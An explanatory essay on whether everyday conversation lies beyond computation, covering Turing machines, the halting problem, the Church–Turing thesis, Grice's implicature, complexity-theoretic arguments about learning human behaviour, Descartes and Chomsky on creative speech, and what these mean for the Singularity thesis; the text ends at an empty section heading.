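# Whether everyday conversation lies beyond computation, and what that would mean for the Singularity

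## Computation, conversation and the Singularity: what the question asks

Some philosophers and scientists hold that ordinary human conversation depends on an ability that no computer program can have. A few of them also argue that if machines can never talk as people do, they will never reach human-level intelligence, and so the runaway self-improvement called the Singularity cannot happen. The dispute involves mathematical logic, linguistics and the philosophy of mind. Much of the confusion in it comes from the word "computable", which has an exact meaning in logic and several loose ones elsewhere.

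### What a computer can and cannot compute

In 1936 the British mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary device, the Turing machine, which is still the standard mathematical model of a computer. It has a tape of unlimited length, divided into squares that each hold one symbol, and a head that sits over one square at a time. At any moment the machine is in one of a finite number of states. A finite list of rules specifies, for each state and the symbol under the head, which symbol to write, whether to move one square left or right, and which state to enter next.

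De Mol (2018), in *Turing Machines*, gives an example of a Turing machine with only two states. It starts on a blank tape. In the first state it writes 0, moves right and switches to the second state. In the second it writes 1, moves right and switches back, so it prints 010101 endlessly. A slightly bigger machine can add. It represents each number by a row of ones, with one extra so that zero also has a mark. To add 3 and 4, it starts with four ones, a zero and five ones. It erases the first one, moves right to the zero and changes it to a one, which makes a single row of nine ones. It then returns to the left end and erases another one, leaving eight, the code for 7.

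Turing also designed a universal machine, which can do the work of any other Turing machine once its tape contains that machine's rules. These rules are what people now call software. Because of this result, we can ask what computers can do in principle without specifying a particular computer, and a faster chip only gives the same answers sooner.

A mathematical function pairs each input with one output, as addition pairs 3 and 4 with 7. A function is computable if some Turing machine produces the right output for every input. The definition sets no limit on time or memory, and De Mol points out that some computable functions would need more memory than anyone could build from all the atoms in the universe.

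There are other functions that no Turing machine can compute. The standard example is the halting problem, which is to decide, for any program and input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. Running the program is not enough, because a program still running after a year might stop the next day.

No program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. If such a program, H, existed, a programmer could use it to build a second program, D. D takes the text of any program and runs H to determine whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. If H outputs "it stops", D runs for ever, and if H outputs "it runs for ever", D stops. When D receives its own text, H's output about D is wrong in either case, so H cannot exist.

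The logician Martin Davis formulated this problem in the early 1950s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), although people commonly credit it to Turing. Turing's 1936 proofs dealt with closely related problems, such as whether a machine will ever print a given symbol. No single program can correctly determine, for every program, whether it will stop, though in many cases the answer is obvious.

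### The Church–Turing thesis and its stronger namesake

The Church–Turing thesis, which Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church reached independently, is that a Turing machine can calculate anything a person could calculate by following a fixed procedure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, such a procedure consists of a finite number of exact instructions and produces the result in a finite number of steps if nobody makes a mistake. A person could carry it out with pencil and paper, and would need no insight, intuition or ingenuity. In 1936 a "computer" was a clerk who did sums for a living, and Turing was describing that clerk's work.

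Most computer scientists accept the thesis. It is hard to prove outright because one of the two ideas it connects, that of a "fixed procedure", is informal. Turing thought the thesis was something between a theorem and a definition.

The name "Church–Turing thesis" is also often used for a much stronger claim. In 1985 the physicists David Deutsch and Stephen Wolfram each proposed that a universal computer can simulate any physical system. A careful modern version says that a universal Turing machine can simulate every finite physical system to any specified accuracy. Some scientists use a claim of this kind as a working assumption. For example, in *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, Wolpert (2024) assumes a physical Church–Turing thesis to apply computer science to the idea that the universe is a simulation.

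The stronger claim is an open question, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists six decades of speculation about physical processes that might violate it. In 1981, for example, Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed that under the ordinary wave equation in three dimensions, computable starting conditions can lead to behaviour that no Turing machine can approximate. Nobody knows whether those starting conditions could occur in nature.

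The difference matters because the original thesis covers only what a person can do by following written instructions without insight. Someone chatting with a friend isn't following written instructions and may well be using insight. The Church–Turing thesis alone therefore gives no reason to think that a computer could take the friend's place. That conclusion requires the stronger claim, or at least the part of it that covers brains. The philosopher John Searle, a well-known critic of AI, conflated the two in 1992 when he wrote that "Church's thesis" makes it trivially true that a computer can simulate the brain. It would also be a mistake to think that the original thesis would be false if brains turned out to do something uncomputable.

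### What a conversation asks of a speaker

Open conversation is everyday talk between people on any subject, with no fixed task or script. For example, two friends are walking home from the theatre. One asks, "Did you enjoy the play?" and the other answers, "The costumes were lovely."

The answer is literally a remark about clothes, but most adults would hear it as "no", or at best "not much". The philosopher Grice (1975) gave the classic account of how this happens in *Logic and Conversation*. He separated what a speaker says from what the speaker implies by saying it, which he called an "implicature", a word he coined. Listeners can work out an implicature because they assume that speakers are cooperating, which means giving as much information as the exchange requires, saying what they believe and have evidence for, staying relevant, and being reasonably clear. When a remark seems to fall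 short of this, listeners look for what the speaker must have had in mind for it to make sense.

One of Grice's own examples closely resembles the costumes example. A tutor writes a reference for a pupil who wants a job in philosophy, and says only that the pupil's English is excellent and his attendance regular. The tutor knows the pupil and knows that the reader wants more than this, so he must be holding back something he would rather not write down, namely that the pupil is no good at philosophy. The friend outside the theatre can reason in the same way. The companion saw the whole play, knew the friend was asking about all of it, and could easily have praised all of it, but praised only one minor part. So the companion probably has no praise for the rest, and expects the friend to notice.

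Grice listed five kinds of information that go into working out an implicature, and the theatre example uses all of them:

- the ordinary meaning of the words, and which play and which costumes they refer to
- the assumption that the speaker is cooperating
- the context, which here is a walk home just after the curtain
- background knowledge, for instance that people mostly go to plays for the story and the acting
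- the fact that both friends have all of this, and that each knows the other has it

A small change in any of them can change the message. If the friend who asked had sewn the costumes, the same four words would be warm praise, though perhaps still a little evasive about the script. If the speaker adds "and everything else was even better", the reply no longer implies "no". Grice called this cancelling an implicature, and it is one reason why nobody can work out what the reply means just by looking it up in a list of hints and their meanings.

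One possible reason the friend didn't just say no is politeness. Grice mentioned "Be polite" as a further maxim that speakers normally observe, but left it outside his main scheme. People often say things that are imprecise, or even contrary to what they believe. *Polite Speech Emerges From Competing Social Goals* (Yoon, Tessler and colleagues, 2020) explains this as a trade-off between informing the listener, being kind and looking good oneself. The trade-off arises, as Yoon and colleagues note, because people have relationships to maintain and a message can threaten the listener's self-image, or "face".

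Suppose the friend who asked had chosen the play and paid for both tickets. A flat "no" would be more informative, but it would sting. "The costumes were lovely" gets most of the verdict across and hurts less. The friend can then laugh and ask whether it was really that bad, or agree about the costumes and talk about supper. Either way, the speaker has to reply with something that fits, on a subject neither of them picked in advance. Grice thought every stage of a conversation rules out some moves as unsuitable, even in casual talk, where the purpose is vague. He also admitted that he found it exceedingly difficult to say how relevance works when people legitimately change the subject.

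None of this shows that the skill is beyond a computer. Yoon and colleagues wrote their three goals into a mathematical model, which predicted quite accurately which remarks people would choose in the delicate situations they studied. Choosing a tactful remark in a controlled study is much simpler than conversing for an evening, but tact itself can evidently be modelled mathematically.

### The Singularity thesis

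Recursive self-improvement is the process in which each generation of AI systems helps to build a better one. The Singularity thesis is the claim that, once machines reach about human level, this process will lead, or is likely to lead, to an intelligence explosion, or a rapid rise to far more than human intelligence. Human level here means artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine at least as capable as people across the full range of mental tasks.

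The reasoning goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he observed that designing machines is itself intellectual work, so a machine that far surpassed people at all intellectual work could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones again. He called the first such machine "the last invention that man need ever make". In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers recasts Good's reasoning as a chain of explicit premises and traces the word "singularity" to a 1983 article by the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge.

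### Five things "non-computational" can mean

Somebody who calls conversation non-computational may have any of these in mind:

1. *Uncomputable*: no Turing machine could get it right in every case, however long it ran.
2. *Intractable*: a Turing machine could do it in principle, but the time or memory it takes grows impossibly large as the problem grows.
3. *Not reducible to rules*: nobody could write down instructions that cover everything a competent speaker does.
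4. *Impossible to model*: no mathematical description of the speaking brain could be good enough for software to reproduce what it does.
5. *Dependent on insight or consciousness*: conversation takes an understanding or a felt experience that running a program cannot supply.

These claims are different but easy to confuse. The truth-table method in logic, for example, tests whether a formula is true under every combination of true and false for its variables. The method is computable, but the table doubles in length with each new variable, so a formula with a hundred variables needs more than 10<sup>30</sup> rows. At that size the method is unusable in practice, for reasons unrelated to the halting problem.

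*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) introduced the Turing test, in which a judge converses by text and must tell a machine from a person. In the same paper, Turing separated rules from computability. He agreed that no set of rules could tell people what to do in every situation. For example, a driver knows to stop at red and go at green, but may not know what to do if a fault makes both lights come on at once. Turing did not think it followed that people are not machines. A person can be aware of a rule of conduct and act on it, whereas a law of nature applies to the person's body regardless, so the lack of a complete set of rules does not show that human behavior falls outside the laws of nature.

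The claim that nobody can model the brain is also different. Its main defenders, Landgrebe and Smith (2022), assume in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* that the brain obeys the laws of physics, and argue that the obstacle is mathematical. A claim about consciousness may not concern behaviour at all, since a machine could in principle answer "The costumes were lovely" at the right moment and feel nothing about the play, the costumes or the friend.

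The evidence that counts also depends on which sense is meant. Computability is a mathematical notion, so only a logical or mathematical argument could prove that some part of thinking is uncomputable, as the computer scientist and philosopher Rapaport argues in *Will AI Succeed?* (2022). His model is the proof that the halting problem is uncomputable, which everyone accepts, and he finds no comparable proof about the mind. A chatbot's clumsiness would not prove uncomputability. The performance of actual machines matters a great deal for the claims about rules and models, since a machine that converses well is at least a candidate counterexample. The same machine would do little to change the mind of someone who believes the consciousness claim.

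The proven limits of computation are also far from small talk. The questions Turing knew a machine must fail on are yes-or-no questions about other machines, such as "Will this machine ever answer 'Yes' to any question?" He contrasted them with "What do you think of Picasso?", which is the kind of question the one about the play is.

### The argument under test

The argument from conversation against the Singularity has three premises and a conclusion. X stands for the supposed non-computational faculty, whatever it is.

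1. Open conversation needs faculty X.
2. No computer can have X or match its results.
3. An intelligence explosion needs machines that converse as people do.
4. So there will be no intelligence explosion.

Each premise can fail separately. The first is false if people have a faculty that no computer can have, such as a mathematician's insight into certain proofs, but don't need it for everyday conversation. Or people might use such a faculty when they talk, and a machine might still produce the same remarks another way, which is why the second premise has to include the words "or match its results". Turing allowed that machines might do something that deserves to be called thinking but is very different from what a person does. The third premise could fail even if the first two were true, because a system might be excellent at designing AI systems and poor at everyday conversation. Landgrebe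 and Smith treat language as a necessary condition for AGI, but whether an intelligence explosion needs AGI in that full sense is a separate question.

X also has to mean the same thing throughout the argument. Suppose a defender supports the first premise by pointing out that no one can write down the rules of conversation, and the second with the proof about halting. Both observations are correct, but they are about different things, so together they establish nothing about machines that talk.

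The argument also has a gap between "computer" and "machine", because its second premise covers only computers while its conclusion covers any machine that could start an explosion. Chalmers points out that the idea of a singularity doesn't require an AI to be a computational system. If brains owe their abilities to some non-computational physical process, engineers might one day build a device that uses the same process. The argument therefore needs a further assumption, either that nobody can build such a device or that only ordinary computers could set off an explosion.

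## Whether conversation could be uncomputable, or too hard to compute

Two of the five senses of "non-computational", uncomputable and intractable, are mathematical. No conversation that people could actually have is uncomputable, and proving this takes little more than counting. Intractability is harder to rule out. Several researchers have found intractable problems that resemble parts of conversation, and one group has published what it regards as a proof that no machine can feasibly learn to behave like a person.

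### A table of every conversation

Suppose a judge and a machine exchange typed messages, with a limit of 1,000 characters for the whole conversation. The keyboard has 30 symbols: 26 letters, a space and three punctuation marks. Each character can be any of the 30, so there are 30<sup>1000</sup>, or about 10<sup>1477</sup>, possible texts, nearly all of them gibberish.

Imagine a table with a row for every text that might be on the screen when the machine's turn comes. Each row holds a reply that a sensible person could give. The row for "Did you enjoy the play?" might hold "The costumes were lovely." If the judge then types "That bad?", the longer text has its own row, which might hold "I did look at my watch." Rows for gibberish can hold "Sorry, what?" The machine finds the row that matches the conversation so far, prints the reply and waits. Since each row includes everything the machine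 has already typed, its replies can stay consistent.

A Turing machine can use any finite table, because its rules can include every row. Conversation within the limit is therefore computable, which means only that some Turing machine replies suitably at every point of every such conversation.

Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, makes this argument with a much higher limit. He allows two people to exchange 10<sup>20</sup> bits (binary digits) before one of them decides that the other is conscious, and remarks that people on the internet tell each other from spam programs after far fewer. He concludes that if something fundamental stops computers from passing the Turing test, "it is not to be found in computability theory". The philosopher Ned Block, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber and others had discussed such tables earlier, when debating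 whether a machine that talks well understands anything.

A good reply can depend on more than the words, such as whether the friend who asked had sewn the costumes, so each row of the table can start with a description of the setting. The description could even include recordings from a camera and a microphone, which are also finite strings of digits. The number of rows grows enormously but stays finite.

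The argument works for any task with finitely many cases, including a piece of the halting problem. Every program that is shorter than 1,000 characters and needs no input either stops or runs for ever, so a table of the correct answers exists. A Turing machine could read from that table, even though nobody has a general method for filling it in. Uncomputability arises only when a single program has to handle infinitely many cases.

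The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose, who argues that no computer can match a mathematician's insight, saw this difficulty. According to Aaronson, Penrose granted that a computer might hold the right answers by chance, but thought the odds absurdly small and asked how such a computer could tell true statements from false ones. Aaronson finds this reply unsatisfying because Penrose had set out to name a task that people can perform and computers can't, but the reply is about what goes on inside the computer.

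### Three objections to the table

In 1997 the computer scientist Peter Wegner argued that interaction is more powerful than algorithms. A textbook Turing machine receives its whole input at the start, works alone and prints an answer, whereas in a conversation each remark depends on the one before. In 2003 Wegner and Dina Goldin extended the claim to human thought. In *Beyond Turing Machines* (2009), Ammon offers a mathematical proof of Wegner's thesis.

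The proof supposes that some Turing machine could print a list, f<sub>1</sub>, f<sub>2</sub>, f<sub>3</sub> and so on, of every computable function that turns whole numbers into whole numbers. It then defines a function g by g(n) = f<sub>n</sub>(n) + 1. Anyone with the list can compute g, so g must be on the list, say in place k. Then g(k) equals f<sub>k</sub>(k), because g is f<sub>k</sub>, but by definition g(k) also equals f<sub>k</sub>(k) + 1. These can't both be true, so no machine can print the full list. Ammon infers that a system capable of this reasoning can always go beyond any machine it meets, and that no Turing machine specified in advance can model natural communication between people and such systems.

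The proof is sound, but the conclusion about communication doesn't follow. The recipe for g is mechanical, as Ammon acknowledges, so a Turing machine can apply it to any other machine's list. The proof shows that no machine can list every computable function, but people don't need such a list to talk about a play. Ammon also warns against reading the result as a refutation of the Church–Turing thesis. Prasse and Rittgen, two earlier critics of Wegner, had pointed out that interacting machines can compute only the functions that Turing machines can.

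The table handles interaction because it has a row for everything the judge might type next, so the machine doesn't have to predict which remark is coming. Interaction can also bring in material from outside. If the world somehow supplied an uncomputable string of digits, a machine could copy it out without computing it.

Another objection is that people are unpredictable, and a friend might answer the same question differently on another night. A table can vary its answers too, if each row holds several replies with a probability for each and the machine picks one at random. Even with only one reply per row, the lack of variation wouldn't show within a single conversation, because the text keeps growing and each row comes up at most once. It would show if a judge came back and typed exactly the same words.

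Randomness doesn't let a machine compute anything uncomputable either. Suppose a program tosses 100 coins and usually gets the right answer. An ordinary Turing machine can go through every possible sequence of 100 tosses, count how often each answer comes up, and report the most common one. This may take a very long time, but the answer is still computable.

Language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, use chance in much this way. They calculate a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one, and then pick a token according to those probabilities. In *How Does Machine Learning Manage Complexity?*, Fortnow (2026) argues that such models owe much of their power to this use of probability. His main theorem concerns a pseudorandom generator, a program that stretches a short random string into a long one that no efficient test can distinguish from coin tosses.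 Assuming that such generators exist, Fortnow proves that the best efficient model of the output gives every string almost the same probability. The model doesn't reproduce the hidden process, but assigns probabilities as if the output were random. Similarly, a friend's choice between "lovely" and "gorgeous" may depend on many small causes that no one could trace, but a machine only has to choose each word about as often as people do.

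The third objection is that conversation has no maximum length, since speakers can always add something and grammar doesn't limit how long a sentence can be. But human lives are finite. Two people who took turns talking without a break for a hundred years, at 150 words a minute, would say about 8 billion words, or fewer than 50 billion characters. Aaronson doubts that it makes sense to extend the Turing test to arbitrarily long conversations, since people define the test and their capacity for conversation is finite.

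If we drop the limit anyway, the table no longer proves that conversation is computable, but that doesn't make it uncomputable. Addition also covers infinitely many cases, and a small Turing machine can add. To show that conversation without the limit is uncomputable, someone would have to find a kind of remark that people can always answer suitably and no single program can. Questions about whether programs stop don't meet this test, because people can suitably answer most of them with "I don't know".

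### How big the program would have to be

The table shows only that a suitable program exists in the mathematical sense. The observable universe contains roughly 10<sup>80</sup> atoms, so nobody could store the table's 10<sup>1477</sup> rows, let alone think of a good reply for each. The argument also doesn't show that a smaller program could do the same job, or that people could find one. A machine that looked up its replies might also understand nothing, as Block thought.

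Computer scientists study these practical limits by asking how the work grows with the size of the problem. A program that compares every word in a conversation of n words with every other word makes about n<sup>2</sup> comparisons, so doubling the conversation's length quadruples the work. Growth in which n is raised to some fixed power is called polynomial, and theorists count polynomial methods as efficient. The table grows exponentially, because each extra character multiplies the number of rows by 30. Aaronson compares the difference between polynomial and exponential growth to the difference between reading a 400-page book and reading every possible 400-page book.

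Aaronson suggests that Penrose should have claimed instead that any program able to pass the Turing test needs resources that grow exponentially with the length of the test, so that nothing much more efficient than the giant table is possible. If so, no computer that fits in the observable universe could simulate a human brain. Aaronson doesn't believe this and knows of no compelling evidence for it, but it isn't trivially false, unlike the claim about computability.

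The brain is evidence against it. A brain has about 10<sup>11</sup> nerve cells and 10<sup>14</sup> connections between them, far too few to store the table. So something compact can hold a conversation. To conclude that a compact *program* can do so, we also need to assume that a computer can efficiently simulate the relevant brain activity. This assumption is a stronger form of the physical Church–Turing thesis, and someone who thinks that brains use an exotic kind of physics could reject it.

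Language models are compact programs too. Fortnow estimates that a leading model can take into account about a million tokens of text, each three or four characters long. With 30 symbols, there are more than 10<sup>4,000,000</sup> texts of that length, and one fixed program produces some reply to every one of them, though tests are needed to show whether the replies are good. These networks are shallow, typically with about a hundred layers, but Fortnow explains that this need not be an obstacle. A model can write down intermediate results and continue from them, much as a Turing machine uses its tape, so it can in principle carry out any polynomial-time computation.

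The mathematician Gil Kalai suggested to Aaronson that an efficient program for conversation might exist but take an exponential amount of work to find. A computer could then simulate the brain in principle, but perhaps only with a program that no human could ever write.

Nobody is likely to prove Kalai's suggestion or the claim about the table soon, because complexity theorists have not yet proved much simpler things. The most famous open question in the field is whether P equals NP. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a program can solve in polynomial time. NP is the class in which a program can *check* a proposed solution in polynomial time, even if finding one seems to take far longer. For example, a finished Sudoku grid is easy to check, but the puzzle can be very hard to solve. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as everything in NP, so an efficient method for one would give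 an efficient method for all of NP. Nearly all researchers believe that P and NP are different, but nobody has proved it.

### Why intractability applies to brains as well

Aaronson stresses that the problems theorists call intractable are generally at least as hard for people as for computers. If people could solve NP-hard problems efficiently, they could also factor enormous numbers, which means finding the primes that multiply together to make them. People are plainly worse at this than computers are.

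Aaronson describes two ways in which people might still be hard to simulate. Writing poetry might be hard in a different way from solving mathematical puzzles, so that skill at one doesn't help with the other. Or people might be unusually good at seeing the overall pattern of a problem. Anyone can see that 1,001 pigeons won't fit into 1,000 holes with one pigeon per hole, whereas many puzzle-solving programs would take an exponential number of steps trying out arrangements. But a program that can count gets the answer immediately. A critic would have to identify patterns that people can see but no efficient program could detect.

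The same reasoning applies to the philosopher Jerry Fodor's worry about the "frame problem", which is how to work out which of one's beliefs a new piece of information affects. If your companion mentions that the lead actor had been ill all week, this bears on your opinion of the acting and perhaps on whether to see the play again, but you know without checking that it doesn't bear on the way to the station. A program that tested every combination of just 100 beliefs would have as hopeless a task as one that wrote out a truth table for 100 variables. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) counts Fodor's argument among those on which language *may* be intractable, because the general frame problem is intractable, but nobody claims that people always solve it exactly. People often forget relevant things, so a machine that sometimes forgot them too could still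 be as good a companion.

Speakers also have to choose words that a particular listener will understand. *Recipient design in human communication* begins with a stranger who stops Ann in the street to ask where to find a supermarket. If the stranger has a foreign accent, Ann may use simpler words. If he is in a car, she may give driving directions. Researchers disagree about how people make these adjustments. Ann might imagine the conversation from the stranger's point of view, or she might follow rough rules, such as using short sentences with anyone who has an accent.

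The difference affects the amount of work. If Ann considered every combination of 20 yes-or-no facts about the stranger, she would have to plan for about a million possible strangers. In 2011 the cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and colleagues analysed a mathematical model of senders who choose signals and receivers who interpret them. They argued that the difficulty of communication depends on the situation. The general problem in their model is intractable, but suitable restrictions make it manageable.

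A result like this doesn't show that people do something computers can't. Ann answers the stranger within a second or two, so if a theory of how she does it requires an intractable calculation, the theory is most likely wrong or too general. *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) recommends that when a theory of a mental ability requires an intractable computation, researchers change it as little as possible until the computation becomes feasible, and then check whether the theory still explains what people do.

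### I know that you know that I know

The shared knowledge that conversation relies on seems to demand an infinite amount of computation. Grice's account requires both speakers to have the relevant background knowledge, and each to know that the other has it. In 1981 the psychologists Herbert Clark and Catherine Marshall examined whether this chain of knowing what the other knows ever ends, and it appears not to.

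The friend who sewed the costumes might not know that you saw her name in the programme. If you then say "The costumes were lovely" as a compliment, she hears a tactful complaint about the play. For her to understand the compliment, she has to know that you know she made the costumes.

Now suppose she saw you reading the programme, but you didn't notice her watching. She knows that you know, but realises you may think she doesn't. So she can't tell whether you are complimenting her or dropping a hint you expect her to recognise. To settle that, you would have to know that she knows that you know. However many levels of this knowledge you both have, a more elaborate example can create a misunderstanding at the next one. Since the levels never end, you could never finish checking them, even at a hundredth of a second each.

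Clark and Marshall answered that people look for a situation that justifies all the levels together, rather than checking them one by one. If the two of you stand side by side and read her name aloud, you both have the information, and you can both see that you both have it. An earlier remark in the same conversation can also justify every level, and so can membership of the same community. Two Londoners can assume that they both know what the Tube is. A program can do this by storing one entry, "we both know she made the costumes", with a rule for deriving any level it needs.

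Logicians have a finite method for this too. They list the situations that might be the real one and draw a line between any two that at least one speaker can't tell apart. A fact is common knowledge if it holds in every situation you can reach from the real one by following any number of lines. A single search of this finite network therefore covers every level of "I know that you know". A computer can do the search quickly unless the network is enormous. It becomes enormous when many separate facts are uncertain, which is a good reason to rely on Clark and Marshall's shortcuts.

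The shortcuts sometimes fail. Two people may think they have agreed to meet "at the theatre" and go to different theatres. But people usually discover and correct such mistakes by asking, and a machine can ask too.

### A claimed proof about learning

The most ambitious result concerns learning from examples, which is how engineers build language models. Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues say they have proved that creating systems with human-like or human-level cognition in this way is intractable. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, working in ideal conditions. She can collect as many error-free examples as she likes, each pairing a situation with something a person might do in it, and she can use any learning method, including those not yet invented. The researchers also grant that thinking is a form of computation, so a suitable program must exist.

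Ingenia's task is to find a program A, no longer than some limit K, whose behaviour is slightly more human than random guessing. For each situation s there is a set B<sub>s</sub> of things that a person might do, taken from the set B of all possible behaviours. The program has to satisfy

Pr[A(s) ∈ B<sub>s</sub>] ≥ |B<sub>s</sub>|/|B| + ε(n).

The left-hand side is the probability that the program does something a person might do. The fraction on the right is the success rate of random guessing, and ε(n) is a small margin. The margin may shrink as n, the length of a situation's description, increases, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time, as long as her chance of success isn't negligible.

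The proof connects this task to a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance. You receive examples that each pair a string of binary digits with a single digit, 0 or 1. You are guaranteed that either some short, efficient program predicts the single digit perfectly, or no short program predicts it noticeably better than a coin toss. You have to say which is true. Hirahara (2022) proved in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* that a problem of this kind is NP-hard.

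If Ingenia had an efficient learning method, you could run it several times on the examples from the puzzle, test the resulting programs on new examples, and keep the best one. If that program clearly beats chance, a perfect program exists; otherwise none does. An efficient learning method would therefore solve an NP-hard problem efficiently, which van Rooij and colleagues take to be impossible. They conclude that any AI system built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", wrong in exponentially many situations however impressive it looks, and they say the same of systems built for separate abilities such as language.

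Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, found a gap in the proof. The examples in the puzzle don't come from people. The proof requires Ingenia's method to be able to learn from *any* examples that an efficient program could generate, but to build a human-like machine, it only has to learn from human behaviour, which has a great deal of structure. Chess players make legal moves, for example, and English speakers mostly produce English sentences. The theorem thus shows that no efficient method can learn everything, which researchers have accepted since the 1980s.

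Guerzhoy illustrates the gap by replacing human behaviour in the proof with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. With no other change, the proof would show that no machine can feasibly learn to sort the photographs, but machines have sorted them successfully since 2012. The same substitution would also show that a machine can't learn to tell light pictures from dark ones.

Conversation raises a similar difficulty, because the theorem's standard is so low that a chatbot seems to pass it easily. Almost every string of 25 characters is nonsense, so a program that answered one question in ten sensibly would do far better than random guessing. This doesn't strictly contradict the theorem, which is about how the difficulty grows as situations become more complex. But van Rooij and colleagues say that existing systems fail even this low standard, and that claim is hard to reconcile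 with chatbots that answer in sentences.

Hirahara's paper gives another reason for caution. In the version of the puzzle that he proved hard, the perfect program just adds up certain digits of the string and outputs whether the total is odd or even. It is easy to find *some* rule of this kind that fits the examples, using the ordinary method for solving simultaneous equations, but hard to decide whether a much shorter program would fit them too. So the difficulty comes largely from the limit K on the program's length, and an engineer with room for a longer program could predict the same examples.

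Guerzhoy doesn't rule out repairing the proof, but he thinks the obstacles are fundamental. A repaired proof would need an exact mathematical definition of human-like behaviour, which nobody has. It would also have to account for real learning systems being better at some kinds of data than others, as certain networks are especially good with images. One could instead look for some part of human behaviour that is provably unlearnable, such as messages encrypted with a secret random key, but other people couldn't learn to predict those either. Guerzhoy adds that he hasn't proved the opposite claim, that learning human behaviour is feasible.

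The theorem, which is about learning from arbitrary data, also depends on an unproved assumption. Hirahara's result is about programs that may toss coins, so it rules out an efficient solution only if such programs can't efficiently solve every problem in NP. This assumption, that NP is not contained in BPP, implies that P and NP are different. No result of 2026 has settled either question. Faster methods for problems that computers could already solve in polynomial time don't affect them, because those methods only replace one power of n with a smaller one.

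In his 2026 paper, Guerzhoy asks whether someone who believes that people are physical systems should make this assumption when arguing about language. Physical processes on Earth produced creatures that talk. If producing such creatures is intractable, then either P equals NP or something exponentially unlikely happened. Guerzhoy would sooner doubt that P and NP are different than accept that something so unlikely happened. An easier answer is to give up the idea that producing creatures that talk is intractable.

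Even so, evolution had billions of years and a whole planet, and engineers have neither. The logician Kurt Gödel wondered in a 1972 letter whether the laws of physics could have formed a human body in the time available, and expected a mathematical theorem to show that it was extremely unlikely. Aaronson sides with modern biology against Gödel, but admits that complexity theorists are nowhere near being able to calculate whether four billion years is a reasonable time for a human brain to evolve. They also can't yet calculate how long engineers should need.

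## Creative speech, unwritten rules and social upbringing

Nobody has written down a complete set of rules for conversation, and many philosophers think nobody could. Some of them conclude that machines will never converse as people do, because machines can only follow rules. This argument is about rules rather than computability or the amount of computation required, and a version of it is three centuries older than the computer.

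### Descartes's language test

In the *Discourse on the Method* (1637), the French philosopher René Descartes asked how anyone could tell a person from a machine that looked and moved like one. He thought animals were machines, so a good enough mechanical ape would be impossible to tell from a real one. But people could recognize a mechanical person by its speech. It might ask what you want if you touched it in one place and cry out in pain if you touched it in another, but it could never vary its words to suit whatever people said to it, which even the dullest person can do. A voice is neither enough for this nor necessary, since magpies and parrots can pronounce words and people born deaf and mute invent signs.

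Descartes also proposed a test of general competence. He called reason a "universal instrument" that works on every occasion, whereas a machine needs a particular arrangement of parts for each action. He thought it "morally impossible", meaning practically impossible, for a machine to contain enough arrangements to cope with everything in life.

A machine of this kind would need one mechanism for "Did you enjoy the play?", another for "Was it any good?" and so on without end. It would be like the giant table of conversations, with mechanisms in place of rows, and Descartes was right that nobody could build it. But he wrongly assumed that every action needs its own parts. Turing's universal machine can do different work with the same parts when the software on its tape changes. The machines Descartes used as examples, clocks and moving figures, can't do this.

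### Chomsky's three marks of ordinary speech

The linguist Noam Chomsky revived Descartes's observation in the 1960s. In *The Galilean Challenge* (Chomsky, 2017) he puts it this way: a machine may be impelled to act but can't be inclined to, whereas with people it is often the reverse. Carchidi (2024), in *Creative Minds Like Ours?*, sets out three marks of ordinary speech that Chomsky drew from Descartes and his followers:

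- It is *unbounded*. There is no limit to the number of different things a person can say.
- It is *stimulus-free*. Nothing in the surroundings or in the speaker's body fixes what the speaker will say.
- It is *appropriate*. Other people recognise that the remark suits the situation.

Chomsky calls speech creative when it is unbounded, not controlled by stimuli, and appropriate to the situation, all three at once. A smoke alarm responds appropriately, but it has only one message, and smoke triggers it. A program that strings words together at random is unbounded, but its output rarely suits the situation.

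The friend outside the theatre could have answered "The costumes were lovely", "I'm starving" or "Remember that *Hamlet* in the car park?" All three would have been suitable, and the question doesn't determine which one the friend gives. Chomsky used this kind of case in 1959 against the psychologist B. F. Skinner, who explained speech as learned responses to stimuli. We can name a stimulus, such as the costumes, an empty stomach or a memory, only after the friend has spoken. As Chomsky wrote in a passage that Carchidi quotes, "we do not know what the current stimuli are until he responds".

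Neither mechanism nor chance seemed to explain this combination. If the situation fixed the remark, the same question would always get the same answer, and if chance produced it, the remark would rarely make sense. Carchidi describes creative speech as neither determined nor random, and says that linguists of Chomsky's school therefore don't usually expect science to explain it.

Chomsky credits Turing, Church and others with showing how a finite object such as a brain can produce an infinite variety of sentences. He treats grammar as a computational system, but says the free use of that system "remains a mystery". He borrows a comparison from two neuroscientists who study how people raise an arm, and who say we have some idea of how the puppet and its strings work but no insight into the puppeteer's mind.

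The argument has a problem, because even a very simple machine can respond differently to the same stimulus. The two-state Turing machine that prints 010101 reads a blank square every time, but it writes 0 on one and 1 on the next because its internal state has changed. If a machine has a large memory, its answer to a question can depend on everything that has happened to it so far. The friend's answer may likewise depend on mood, memory and a guess about what the other person hopes to hear. A mechanism can also include chance, as in the table with several replies per row.

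*'Incited and Inclined but Not Impelled'* (2026), a paper that defends Chomsky's view, replies that pointing to complicated internal states explains very little. A speaker could say infinitely many things, and nobody has explained how people keep choosing ones that fit. This fairly describes what science lacks, but it doesn't show that no mechanism could do the choosing. The paper accepts that a scientific explanation is possible, and Carchidi doesn't rule out creative speech in a silicon machine.

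### Are language models impelled or inclined?

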